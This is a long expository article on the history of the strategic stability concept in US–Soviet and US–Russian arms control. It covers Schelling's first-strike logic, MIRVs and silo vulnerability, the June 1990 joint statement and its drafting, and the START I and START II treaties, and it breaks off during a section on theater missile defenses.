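# How American and Russian definitions of strategic stability diverged after 1990

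## What does strategic stability mean?

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy and arms control. The narrow definition, which is closest to the term's Cold War origins, describes a relationship in which neither of two nuclear-armed states has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces. Broad definitions add other things, such as conventional weapons, space systems or the political relations between states. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement that made strategic stability an aim of future American–Soviet arms talks, but the two governments have since used the term to mean rather different things. The term came from an older American argument about surprise attack, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing that argument.

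### The fear of a first strike

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Counterforce is the broader term for nuclear or conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command.

In the early 1950s American planners were not sure that they had a second-strike capability. Michael Gerson tells the story in the edited volume *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013). Albert Wohlstetter, who led a RAND Corporation study of bomber bases for the US Air Force, calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the United States planned to move overseas before a war. While the bombers remained so exposed, President Eisenhower's answer was to get them into the air first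 if a Soviet attack looked imminent. American strategists generally did not ask until later in the decade whether Soviet leaders with vulnerable forces would reason the same way. Gerson points out that they had almost no evidence about Soviet thinking and largely assumed that it mirrored their own. That assumption may have been right. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports that Soviet war planning in the 1960s relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, in part because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to pre-empt too.

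In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) worked out what happens when both sides are in this position. He starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar might prefer just to leave. But each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to fire.

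Schelling then assigned numbers to a simple version of the problem. Each side values continued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war in which both attack at once at 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. Both prefer peace to winning, so neither has a reason of its own to attack. But each side might attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If the probability of this is 20 percent for each side, choosing to hold back is worth 0.64 as long as the other side also means to hold back, while attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose to hold back. At 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both choose to attack.

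The general rule is short. If a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and suffering one costs the same amount, peace holds only while the chance that the other side attacks anyway stays below 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, the threshold is 50 percent. With *h* at 0.9, a 10 percent risk would be enough to tip both sides into war. (Schelling had wanted to see whether the two fears would feed each other gradually. In this version they don't: nothing happens up to the threshold, and past it both sides attack.)

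Arms controllers could do little about irrational leaders, but they could influence *h*, because the value of surprise depends on how much of the other side's force an attacker can destroy. Schelling therefore cared less about whether the two arsenals were equal than about whether either side could take away the other's ability to strike back by striking first. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving one.

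Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to strike. It requires survivable weapons, but Acton argues that these are not enough, because panic, bad advice or a misread signal can also push a leader to act. He also doubts that a frightened government would launch an all-out first strike, and thinks limited nuclear use, meant to scare the opponent into backing down, is much more likely.

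Fear of a first strike can also drive a nuclear buildup over years. Arms-race stability means that neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear forces out of fear for their survival. Acton's best example is Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and worry about vulnerability also seems to have been important in his decision that year to expand the Soviet long-range force. There is better historical evidence that fear of a first strike drives buildups than that it leads states to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. It has changed deployments and raised alert levels, but it has never led a state to use a nuclear weapon, so the case for worrying about crisis stability rests on war plans, a few alarming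 episodes and Schelling's logic.

### Silos, warheads and submarines

In the late 1960s the United States began testing MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. They were intended partly for counterforce from the start. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* quotes John Foster, then the Pentagon's research director, as saying that the targets had come to outnumber Minuteman missiles.

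A hypothetical example shows why this worried people. Each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo, so destroying all 100 of the other side's silos takes 200 warheads.

- With ten warheads on each missile, 20 missiles carry those 200 warheads. The attacker destroys 1,000 warheads in their silos and still has 80 missiles, carrying 800 warheads.
- With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles and has 100. If it fires all of them it destroys 50 silos, and it then has nothing left against the 50 missiles that survive.

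An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, generalizes the calculation by dividing the number of warheads in a silo by the number needed to destroy it. In the first case the result is five, so each warhead the attacker uses destroys five of the victim's. In the second it is one half, so the attacker uses up its own warheads faster than it destroys the victim's.

MIRVs on land-based missiles thus make a surprise attack more attractive in two ways, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* distinguishes as capability and incentive. The attacker can strike with part of its force and keep the rest in reserve, and each silo it targets holds more warheads. The silos' owner can see this too, so in a crisis it has reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, because it may lose its missiles if it waits. The Strategist's *Mo' MIRVs, mo' problems* describes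 this as a "use it or lose it" mentality.

MIRVs also undid a reassuring result that Schelling had reached when each missile carried one warhead. He assumed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Larger forces on both sides were therefore harder to disarm, and a treaty that allowed many missiles could be more stabilizing than one that allowed few. But with ten warheads on each missile, an attacker needs only 240 missiles to carry 2,400 warheads, so larger forces no longer provide this protection.

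*In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2021) defends the Soviet choice to put many warheads on each heavy missile. If only a handful of some 200 heavy missiles would survive an American attack, a planner who wants to retaliate would much rather have ten warheads on each survivor than one. The post also estimates that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were far less effective than the arithmetic suggests. They could have destroyed only about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos, and could hope to destroy more than half only in the 1980s. Both points seem fair, and the first does not really conflict with the worry about MIRVs. A weapon can make sense for a country that expects to be attacked and still make its adversary more tempted to strike first. The second point shows that the example depends on assuming that weapons work as designed.

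The calculation also applies only to missiles in silos, because an attacker can assign two warheads to a target only if it knows where the target is. Putting ten warheads on a missile carried by a submarine or a moving truck does not make it much easier to destroy. Acton notes that, for most of the Cold War, submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to threaten the other side's silos. They therefore came close to Schelling's ideal of a weapon that could punish an attacker but could not disarm anyone. However, sending mobile forces out of their bases during a crisis can look like preparation for war, and it raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

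Missile defenses affect the same calculation because, after a first strike, they face only the missiles that survived it. Suppose the attacker in the ten-warhead case misses five silos, and the other side retaliates with the 50 warheads left in them. A hundred interceptors would be close to useless against the 1,000 warheads of an undamaged force, but they might stop many of those 50. A defense too weak to stop a full attack can therefore make a first strike more attractive, and an opponent who fears this has reason to build more missiles. This link between the number of offensive missiles a side needs and the defenses it faces is called the offense–defense relationship. (What the defense protects also matters. Schelling thought that defending Chicago would do little for deterrence, while a defense that guaranteed the survival of much of the bomber force would do a great deal.) The ABM Treaty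 of 1972 dealt with this problem by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against strategic ballistic missiles. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, and a 1974 protocol cut that to a single site. It also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling credits Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, with persuading the Soviets that missile defenses go together with pre-emptive attack. Acton acknowledges that Moscow may have signed the treaty for other reasons.

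### Whose theory was it?

Nearly all of this theory is American. The Russian scholar Suslov (2020) writes in *S – Strategic Stability* that the Soviet Union had no open theory of nuclear deterrence until the late 1980s, and that the term "strategic stability" entered Russian foreign policy only then.

Soviet diplomats, however, took a broader view than the Americans of what made surprise attack likely. At a conference of experts on the subject in Geneva in late 1958, by Gerson's account, the Americans wanted a technical discussion of how to inspect weapons. The Soviet delegation proposed cutting the number of foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany, because it believed these sources of tension created the risk. The conference ended in December without an agreement. Hardly anyone yet used the term "strategic stability", so it would be a stretch to call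 the Soviet position a broad definition of it. Still, the difference in approach predates the joint statement by three decades, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the breadth of the Russian definition as a post-1990 development.

### Warner's three senses

Edward Warner, who represented the US secretary of defense at the talks on the New START treaty, sorted the uses of the term into three in remarks at a conference in August 2011. Acton sets them out from narrowest to broadest:

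1. Neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms-race stability).
2. Nuclear-armed states are not in armed conflict with each other.
3. States in a region, or in the world as a whole, enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

*Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes the first definition, the narrow one, as its baseline and finds it close to the 1990 joint statement. Even this definition is a little broader than Schelling's idea, because it covers first use for any motive, including first use by a country that is losing a conventional war and expects no nuclear attack. Acton would narrow the definition to exclude such cases.

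Warner's senses make a useful scale, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting another. Two states with secure nuclear forces could fight a border war, which would fail the second test while perhaps passing the first. Two states at peace would pass the second test but could fail the first if their only nuclear weapons were vulnerable ten-warhead missiles.

The other caution, which matters more for the dispute between Washington and Moscow, is that the scale sorts definitions by the condition they describe, not by the weapons they cover. A government may include long-range conventional missiles because they could destroy silos and so weaken its ability to retaliate. Its definition is then broad in that it covers more than nuclear forces, but it still describes stability in Warner's first sense. If the same government includes troop levels because they sour relations between neighbors, it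 is using the second or third sense. Russian and American officials have at times done both.

### The treaties

Five agreements recur in the dispute:

- **ABM Treaty** (signed May 1972): limited defenses against strategic ballistic missiles, until the United States withdrew in June 2002.
- **START I** (signed July 1991): capped each side at 6,000 warheads under its counting rules; in force from 1994 to 2009.
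- **START II** (signed January 1993): would have banned MIRVs on land-based intercontinental missiles; never entered into force.
- **SORT** (signed May 2002): set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads; New START replaced it in 2011.
- **New START** (signed April 2010): capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its own counting rules; expired in February 2026.

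## What did Bush and Gorbachev agree in June 1990?

On June 1, 1990, during Gorbachev's visit to Washington, the two presidents issued two joint statements on long-range nuclear arms. One set out the main provisions of START I, which their negotiators had not yet finished. The other, which people still quote in arguments about strategic stability, dealt with the talks that would follow START I. It consists of a paragraph of objectives, five clauses and a closing sentence, and much of the later dispute concerns its exact wording.

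### The text

The two governments agreed to hold new talks on strategic offensive arms and on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms, according to the full text published by the George H.W. Bush Library (1990). The talks were to reduce the risk of war, "particularly nuclear war", and to ensure "strategic stability, transparency and predictability" through further cuts in both arsenals. To do this, the governments would seek agreements to make nuclear forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike, and establish "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses".

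The five clauses then cover the following:

1. **The next talks.** The sides would finish START I that year and begin consultations on new talks once they had signed it. Each would be free to raise any issue about any strategic offensive arms. Negotiations on missile defense and space would continue in Geneva. The future talks would take up "strategic stability issues of interest to them", including the offense–defense relationship, with account taken of reductions and of "development of new technologies".
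2. **Reductions.** Further cuts would be "consistent with enhancing strategic stability". The emphasis would fall on removing incentives for a first strike, on putting fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle (a missile or bomber) and on favoring highly survivable systems. The sides would look for measures on "the question of heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs", ICBMs being land-based intercontinental missiles.
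3. **Data.** At the start of each year, for as long as START I lasted, each side would tell the other how it planned to change its numbers of strategic offensive arms by the end of that year.
4. **Accidents and surprises.** The sides would seek further measures to make their military activities predictable and so reduce the chance of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough".
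5. **Other states.** Other countries should also help to reduce the risk of nuclear war, particularly by preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The clause on reductions follows directly from the arithmetic of silos and warheads. "Heavy missiles" meant mainly the Soviet SS-18, a silo-based missile with ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles. The clauses on data and accidents deal with ignorance and mistakes, and have little bearing on which weapons a country should own. The appeal to other states created no obligations, although the United States sent both June 1 statements to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral forum in Geneva, later that month, according to a UN (1990) catalog entry.

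### Did the statement define strategic stability?

The body of the text uses the term "strategic stability" three times without defining it: as an aim alongside transparency and predictability, as a label for a group of issues, and as something that reductions should enhance.

The definition that people usually attribute to the statement comes from Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control scholar who advised the Soviet START delegation in Geneva, and from others who read the statement as he does. In *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, Arbatov calls the statement the two countries' first and last "joint formal legal" definition, and gives the definition as a state of strategic relations that is "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". The words about removing incentives appear in the statement, but Arbatov added "state of strategic relations". The abstract of Arbatov (2021),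 in *Global Stability in the Nuclear World*, puts the whole definition in quotation marks, as if the two governments had written it.

Other sources paraphrase the definition in still more ways, which is unusual for an agreed definition. A 2010 survey by Arbatov's team, cited in an article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs, describes "a balance between the strategic forces" in which there are no incentives for a first strike. Troitskiy (2021) writes that the sides defined strategic stability as a lack of incentives for a nuclear strike, without the word "first". Zolotarev (2017), in *Strategic Stability Revisited*, refers to a notion "agreed upon in 1990" under which neither party had a motive to strike first.

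Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general and former deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff's treaty department, denies that the statement contains a definition or that anyone was assigned to write one. Anufriev (2024), in *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, put this objection to Arbatov in an interview. Arbatov agreed that the text offers no cohesive definition. He said it was long and disorganized because it was a compromise between the two states and apparently between factions inside each. But he still thinks a careful reader can find a definition there. He says the aim is to remove incentives for a first strike, and the text gives three ways to do it: fewer warheads per delivery vehicle and more survivable systems, which make a disarming attack harder, and an appropriate offense–defense relationship, which prevents the attacker from intercepting the retaliation.

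The grammar counts against his reading. In the clause on reductions, the sides place emphasis "on" removing incentives, "on" reducing the concentration of warheads and "on" survivable systems, which gives the three equal rank. The opening paragraph has a similar list, with survivability first. Neither list presents removing incentives as the goal and the other items as means.

Still, Arbatov gives a fair account of what most of the text was for. Its concern with how many warheads sit on one missile in a silo is hard to explain except as worry about a first strike. The companion statement on START I, also published by the George H.W. Bush Library, links stability to first strikes more closely than anything in the text he quotes. In it, the presidents described the coming reductions as "designed to make a first strike less plausible" and expected the result to be "greater stability and a lower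 risk of war". So both governments did associate stability with weak incentives for a first strike. But Arbatov is wrong to call the text he quotes a formal legal definition, because it announced what the two governments would seek in future talks and committed neither of them to any particular reduction.

His one-sentence version also leaves out things that mattered later, most importantly the relationship between offense and defense. Arbatov himself keeps that relationship as a principle, but it is lost when people quote only the words about a first strike. The 1990 text mentions it three times and lists it among "strategic stability issues". A Russian official who treats missile defense as part of strategic stability is therefore relying on that text and has not broadened it.

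Arbatov also describes the relationship between offense and defense as one that had to be "mutually acceptable", but the word in the 1990 text is "appropriate". Within a negotiation the two terms mean much the same, since both sides must accept any agreement they reach. Without an agreement, "mutually acceptable" would give each side a veto over the other's defenses that "appropriate" does not.

The narrow definition does not match the statement exactly either. It covers incentives to build up nuclear forces, which the statement does not mention. The closest the statement comes is the annual exchange of data. The statement also refers only to a first *strike*, while the narrow definition covers first *use* for any reason. Arbatov evidently sees this gap, since he has proposed adding first use to the definition.

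To find a broad definition of strategic stability in the statement, a reader has to add at least as much to the text as Arbatov does. The statement links accidents and terrorism to the risk of nuclear war but does not call them matters of strategic stability, and it never mentions conventional weapons or political relations. A broad reading has some support, because the word "including" leaves the list of strategic stability issues open and the objectives cover the risk of war in general.

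### The quarrel over missile defense

The word "appropriate" covered a disagreement that was by then seven years old. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles, partly in space. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks, sets out what each side made of it. Reagan contrasted stability that rested on "offensive threat" with "a truly lasting stability" that would rest on defenses. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov replied that such defenses would give the United States the potential for a first strike, because they would take away the other side's ability to retaliate. In March 1984 his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, wrote to Reagan that large-scale missile defenses contradicted the aim of strengthening strategic stability. (So Soviet leaders were using the term some years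 earlier than Suslov allows, though at first mainly as a weapon against SDI.)

Andropov made the standard American argument against missile defense, which was that a country striking first would need its defense to stop only a weakened retaliation. Reagan had abandoned that argument, and the Soviet leadership had adopted it.

The Soviet Union walked out of the strategic arms talks in December 1983. In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko met in Geneva to restart them, and agreed to hold new talks on both space and nuclear arms. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, all the questions would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The two sides also made strengthening strategic stability an objective of the talks. Later accounts tend to date the first agreed use of the term too late. *Stability by Any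 Other Name* dates it to 1990, and another article in Russia in Global Affairs dates it to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, even January 1985 was not the first time the Soviet side had accepted such language in a joint declaration.

The phrase about interrelationship was close to Gromyko's own. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that on arriving in Geneva he had called for talks on "this complex of interrelated questions". Another report in the Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who called parts of the communiqué "mushy compromise language", and Shultz, who stressed that the United States would discuss its research on space weapons but not abandon it. Both governments had accepted the sentence, but neither had changed its position. When the delegations returned to Geneva two months later for the first round, the chief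 Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, repeated the formula almost word for word, while the American arrival statement did not mention space weapons, as NZPA's *Moscow team arrives for Geneva parley* reported.

For Moscow, interrelationship meant that there could be no cuts in offensive missiles without new limits on SDI. Over the next four years it gave this up in stages:

- In September 1985 it offered deep offensive cuts, on condition that both sides banned space weapons.
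- In May 1986 it asked instead for a set of agreements, among them a promise that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years.
- At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev reduced this to ten years, with research on space-based systems confined to the laboratory.
- From April 1987 Soviet negotiators accepted that some research could take place outside the laboratory, and proposed a list of devices that neither side would put into space.

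The Americans responded to the last of these by offering briefings, data exchanges, observation of some tests and visits to facilities, but they would not accept limits on testing.

The final step came in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to Bush suggesting that they "set aside, for the time being, our conceptual argument" over whether weapons in space would strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze brought the letter to the United States. During the visit, which included Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he made clear that START no longer depended on a new agreement about space. The State Department's *Preface* to its START I documents lists this among the key moments of the negotiation, because the Soviet Union had long insisted that the United States first pledge to stay in the ABM Treaty. In return, Shevardnadze asked for talks on which SDI activities the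 treaty permitted, but the Americans refused.

Gorbachev accepted such a one-sided trade because he did not believe that small advantages mattered much when either country could destroy the other, and because he needed relief from military spending. But he had only postponed the argument about defenses, which returned nine months later as an item for the next round of talks.

### Drafting the statement

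The American interest in missiles with many warheads came more immediately from pressure in Congress than from strategic theory. On February 22, 1990, by the State Department's account, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner told Bush that Congress would not approve the rest of the decade's strategic modernization without a major arms control breakthrough. The remaining programs were the rail-based MX missile, the small single-warhead Midgetman missile, large numbers of B-2 bombers and steady funding for SDI. On a State Department paper from those weeks, Bush wrote "Major Dramatic proposal" and an instruction to go ahead, dated March 15, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Chapter 4, February–April 1990*. Five days later he proposed to Gorbachev that START I eliminate mobile missiles with MIRVs and that the next treaty eliminate all land-based missiles with MIRVs.

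The proposal fitted the theory of crisis stability, and it also suited American forces. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, against 24 percent for the United States, which had half of its warheads at sea. A ban on land-based MIRVs would therefore mostly affect the Soviet Union. During the earlier talks, a Soviet general had complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

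Even so, some Soviet officials wanted to move in the same direction. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry thought their country's silo-based missiles had become too vulnerable, and preferred to rely on mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. This was probably the closest the two sides came to a real common understanding behind the text.

The two sides put the statement together late. In a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from before the summit, Shevardnadze suggests a declaration of intentions for the next phase of START, and Baker replies that the Americans had in mind a joint statement. Seitz's *Draft U.S.-Soviet Summit Joint Statement* (1990), sent to Baker in mid-May, still had a blank section on follow-on talks, and on defense and space it mentioned only a possible agreement on "predictability measures". The main business was START I. In the National Security Archive's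 *Record of conversation* (1990), Gorbachev tells the two delegations on May 18 that they will review what they have "and what still remains to be done". This lends some support to Koltunov, since nobody seems to have set aside time to define a concept.

Another State Department memorandum records the two delegations' argument over the draft. The Americans named three points of difference, and the published text shows how each was settled.

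| What the Americans wanted | What the statement contains |
|---|---|
| No mention of reductions in the opening paragraph | Stability "through further stabilizing reductions" |
| Discussion of "a cooperative transition to a proper balance" between offense and defense | Discussion of "the relationship" between them |
| A ban on mobile MIRVed ICBMs, leading to the elimination of all land-based ones | Fewer warheads on delivery vehicles "as a whole", including measures on "the question of" heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs |

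The row on defenses is the most important. The word "transition" implied a move toward Reagan's idea of a world that relied more on defenses. The Soviet side had put brackets around the whole paragraph to show that it had not accepted the language, although the Americans believed they had settled it in Geneva. "Relationship" implied no such move, so each government could sign it without changing its view.

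The change on warheads also helped the Soviet side. "As a whole" brings in submarines and bombers, which carried most American warheads, and a plan to eliminate a class of missiles has become a "question". (When Karpov heard the American proposal on MIRVs, he replied that it was news to him.)

The Americans gave ground on all three points. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START I was a victory for the American idea of strategic stability, and it makes a strong case about the treaty. The statement about future talks looks more like a draw, which is not so surprising, since it is easier to offer generous wording about the future than to give up missiles.

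### What each side expected from the next talks

In a letter to former President Richard Nixon dated June 18 (White House 1990), Bush wrote that he had pressed the Soviets to go beyond their agreement to cut the SS-18 force from 308 missiles to 154. They had "flatly rejected" every proposal, even a limit on annual test flights, so he would make the SS-18 a priority in the follow-on talks. Bush also wrote that agreement on the broad objectives of those talks made the need to pursue American strategic modernization "all the more compelling". He presumably meant that new weapons would give him something to bargain with, but a Soviet reader might have wondered how they would remove incentives for a first strike.

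According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Gorbachev's advisers hoped that the new talks would correct START I's counting rules, which they thought favored the United States, and its failure to address missile defense or limit the ability of advanced nuclear and conventional weapons to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. The freedom to raise any issue about any strategic offensive arms suited both governments because each was concerned about different weapons.

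Sea-launched cruise missiles were the obvious Soviet candidate, since START I was going to leave them unconstrained, as the companion statement of June 1 confirmed. Soviet negotiators had earlier sought limits on both conventional and nuclear versions, partly because inspectors would have trouble telling them apart. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Baker wrote to Shevardnadze that Washington could not "permit START to limit our conventional capabilities". Conventional precision strike was thus already part of the Soviet complaint about the strategic balance in 1990, though the joint statement neither mentions it nor excludes it.

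The reference to "new technologies" is just as ambiguous, and nothing in the text favors either of two readings. An SDI supporter could take it to mean that defenses were improving and that the balance should shift toward them, while a Soviet negotiator could take it as a reason to restrict weapons in space before they arrived.

Even survivability, which looks like the least controversial term in the statement, had been disputed. The United States had spent the first years of the talks trying to ban mobile ICBMs, the Soviet Union's main remedy for vulnerable silos. American officials cited the difficulty of verification, but privately they also complained that they had "no ability to effectively target" the missiles. In March 1988 they signaled that they could drop the proposed ban if verification could be made to work. The statement also does not mention accuracy. The new American Trident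 II submarine missile qualified as highly survivable because it was very hard to find, but it was also increasingly able to destroy silos, which added to the Soviet fear of a first strike.

Gorbachev himself wanted to go well beyond his advisers' list. When he and Bush met in Moscow in July 1991 to sign START I, he proposed "a new concept of strategic stability" that would cover the military balance, political and economic stability in Europe, coordinated policy in southern Africa, and a common approach to India and China. He also raised water, the environment and world population growth. He offered this broad definition barely a year after the joint statement, as a basis for partnership rather than as a grievance. Bush answered the topics one by one and did not mention the concept.

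## How far did the 1990s put the agreement into practice?

START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed at their July 1991 meeting, cites the June 1990 statement in its preamble. But the treaty is a poor test of the statement, because negotiators had settled most of the treaty's terms by June 1990 and the statement was about the next round of talks. Those talks led to START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993. On paper, the two treaties together met most of the statement's goals for missiles and warheads. On defenses, the two governments continued to agree that the ABM Treaty was essential but still disagreed about whether it could change.

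### Heavy missiles and MIRVs

START I allowed each side 154 heavy missiles, half the existing Soviet force, carrying a total of 1,540 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the full terms, which also ban the obvious ways of evading that limit. Neither side could build a new type of heavy missile, make an existing type more powerful, put one on a mobile launcher, or build more silos for them except as replacements. The Soviet Union also could not remove warheads from its SS-18s to make room for more on other missiles.

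The treaty still allowed up to ten warheads on a missile. The remaining 1,540 warheads would have been enough to attack 770 silos with two warheads each.

START II went much further. Its second article, as published in NTI's *START II*, required each side to eliminate or convert every launcher for land-based missiles with more than one warhead by January 1, 2003. A September 1997 protocol moved the deadline to the end of 2007, with the weapons due to be deactivated by the end of 2003.

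| | START I | START II, final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 6,000 | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | 154 | None |
| Other land-based missiles with MIRVs | Allowed; at most 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles | None |
| Warheads on submarines | No separate limit; at most 4,900 on all ballistic missiles | 1,700 to 1,750 |
| Bombers without long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Count as one warhead each | Count by the weapons they are equipped to carry |

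The ban on land-based MIRVs is the clearest application of the idea the two governments shared in 1990. With only one warhead in each silo, an attacker uses up more warheads than it destroys, and a ban achieves this without requiring either side to trust the other's intentions. It addresses two of the points the 1990 statement emphasized, first-strike incentives and the concentration of warheads. It also pushes both sides toward survivable systems, the third point, because submarines could keep their MIRVs.

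It was also the American proposal of March 1990, which the Soviet side had reduced to a "question" in the joint statement. The White House summary reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000) says that the elimination of the SS-18s "fully achieves a long-standing US goal". The limits allowed half or more of the permitted warheads to be at sea, which suited the American force, and START II did not restrict the growing accuracy of submarine missiles. A Russian planner could accept the theory and still see that Russia was giving up more.

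The two countries would also have complied in different ways. Russia would have had to destroy its SS-18s, while the United States could have kept its Minuteman III missiles and removed warheads from them. A joint statement described in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* let it do so at any time up to the end of 2007. Stored warheads can be put back on missiles, which is a problem for arms-race stability more than for crisis stability. The two governments later acknowledged this problem by making "prevention of a rapid build-up" in warheads an aim of the next treaty.

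Russia was going to lose many of the SS-18s anyway. Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that only 180 of the 308 were still in operation, that these had outlived their planned service life, and that all would have to be retired by 2007 with or without the treaty. Replacing them was the harder problem for Moscow, since a poor country gets more warheads for its money by putting several on each missile.

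### Weapons that the treaties left out

Gorbachev's advisers had wanted the next talks to deal with sea-launched cruise missiles and advanced conventional weapons, but they got very little. Alongside START I, each government promised to declare its planned deployments of long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles every year and to deploy no more than 880. The promise was political, not legally binding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, an official American commentary, 880 was also more than the United States had or planned to have. Bush did far more on his own in September 1991, when he announced the withdrawal of all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Neither measure covered conventional cruise missiles.

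The question of conventional weapons came up again just before the signing, after American negotiators told the Soviet side about the TSSAM, a new air-launched cruise missile with a non-nuclear warhead. The Soviet side replied that large numbers of these missiles would harm the durability of START and the stability it provided (Federation of American Scientists, *Joint Statements*, 1991). The Americans called the concern "totally unfounded" because the missile was short-range, non-nuclear and not subject to the treaty. Part of the Soviet worry was about inspection, since a B-2 bomber tested with the TSSAM might turn out to be able to carry nuclear cruise missiles too. The exchange is therefore only partial evidence that Moscow already counted conventional weapons as a threat to stability five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

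### The Soviet condition of June 1991

The dispute over defenses had returned six weeks earlier. On June 13, 1991, Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, and Deputy Foreign Minister Alexei Obukhov read each other statements on how START related to the ABM Treaty. Obukhov said START could be "effective and viable" only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty "as signed on May 26, 1972". He added that an American withdrawal from that treaty, or a material breach of it, would be grounds for leaving START.

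Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet delegation at the end of the talks, recalls that the reason was the one Andropov had given in 1983. The words "as signed" were meant to exclude any later reinterpretation that might permit SDI.

Brooks replied that the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from invoking its supreme interests, but that the Soviet claim about the ABM Treaty had no "legal or military foundation". He said the treaty had already changed since 1972 and might change again or be replaced through negotiations "to which the Soviet Union committed in the June 1990 Summit Joint Statement".

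The Soviet side took the appropriate relationship between offense and defense in the 1990 statement to be the one set by the ABM Treaty, while the American side read the statement as a commitment to negotiate about a different one. Both readings fit the words, since the statement promised talks on the relationship and never mentioned the treaty. A year after the summit, the two governments were relying on incompatible versions of the agreement, and they signed START I without resolving the difference. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991) records that Brooks used the closing session in July to praise the cuts in land-based missiles, the "most destabilizing and dangerous of weapons". Nazarkin singled out no type of missile, and reminded him that their leaders had agreed to further talks on nuclear and space arms.

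### A shared defense

For a while, the end of the Cold War seemed to offer a solution. In February 1992, Bush and Yeltsin declared that their countries did not regard each other as "potential adversaries" (Los Angeles Times, *Text of the Declaration on U.S.-Russia Relations*). If so, the two countries might build defenses together against somebody else.

On June 17 they issued a statement on a Global Protection System, a proposed joint defense against limited ballistic missile attacks. The *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, said a high-level group would examine an early warning center, cooperation on defensive technology, and a legal basis that might include "possible changes to existing treaties". A year earlier Moscow had insisted on the ABM Treaty as signed, and now its president was prepared to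 discuss treaty changes. But Russia would help design and run the proposed system, so it could hardly take away Russia's ability to retaliate. Nothing in the statement suggests that he would have accepted a purely American system.

The two countries never built the Global Protection System, but the preamble of START II (Interkomitet, *Treaty on Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) refers to both the ABM Treaty and the statement on the system. Either government could therefore find support in the preamble for its own view of defenses.

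### Theater and strategic defenses

The next, more modest effort concerned the line between strategic and theater missile defenses. The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against strategic missiles but not theater defenses, which are meant to stop shorter-range missiles, and it did not define the exact boundary between them. A system good enough to stop a fast medium-range missile may have some ability to stop a strategic one, so the United States could in principle build part of a forbidden strategic defense and call it a theater defense.

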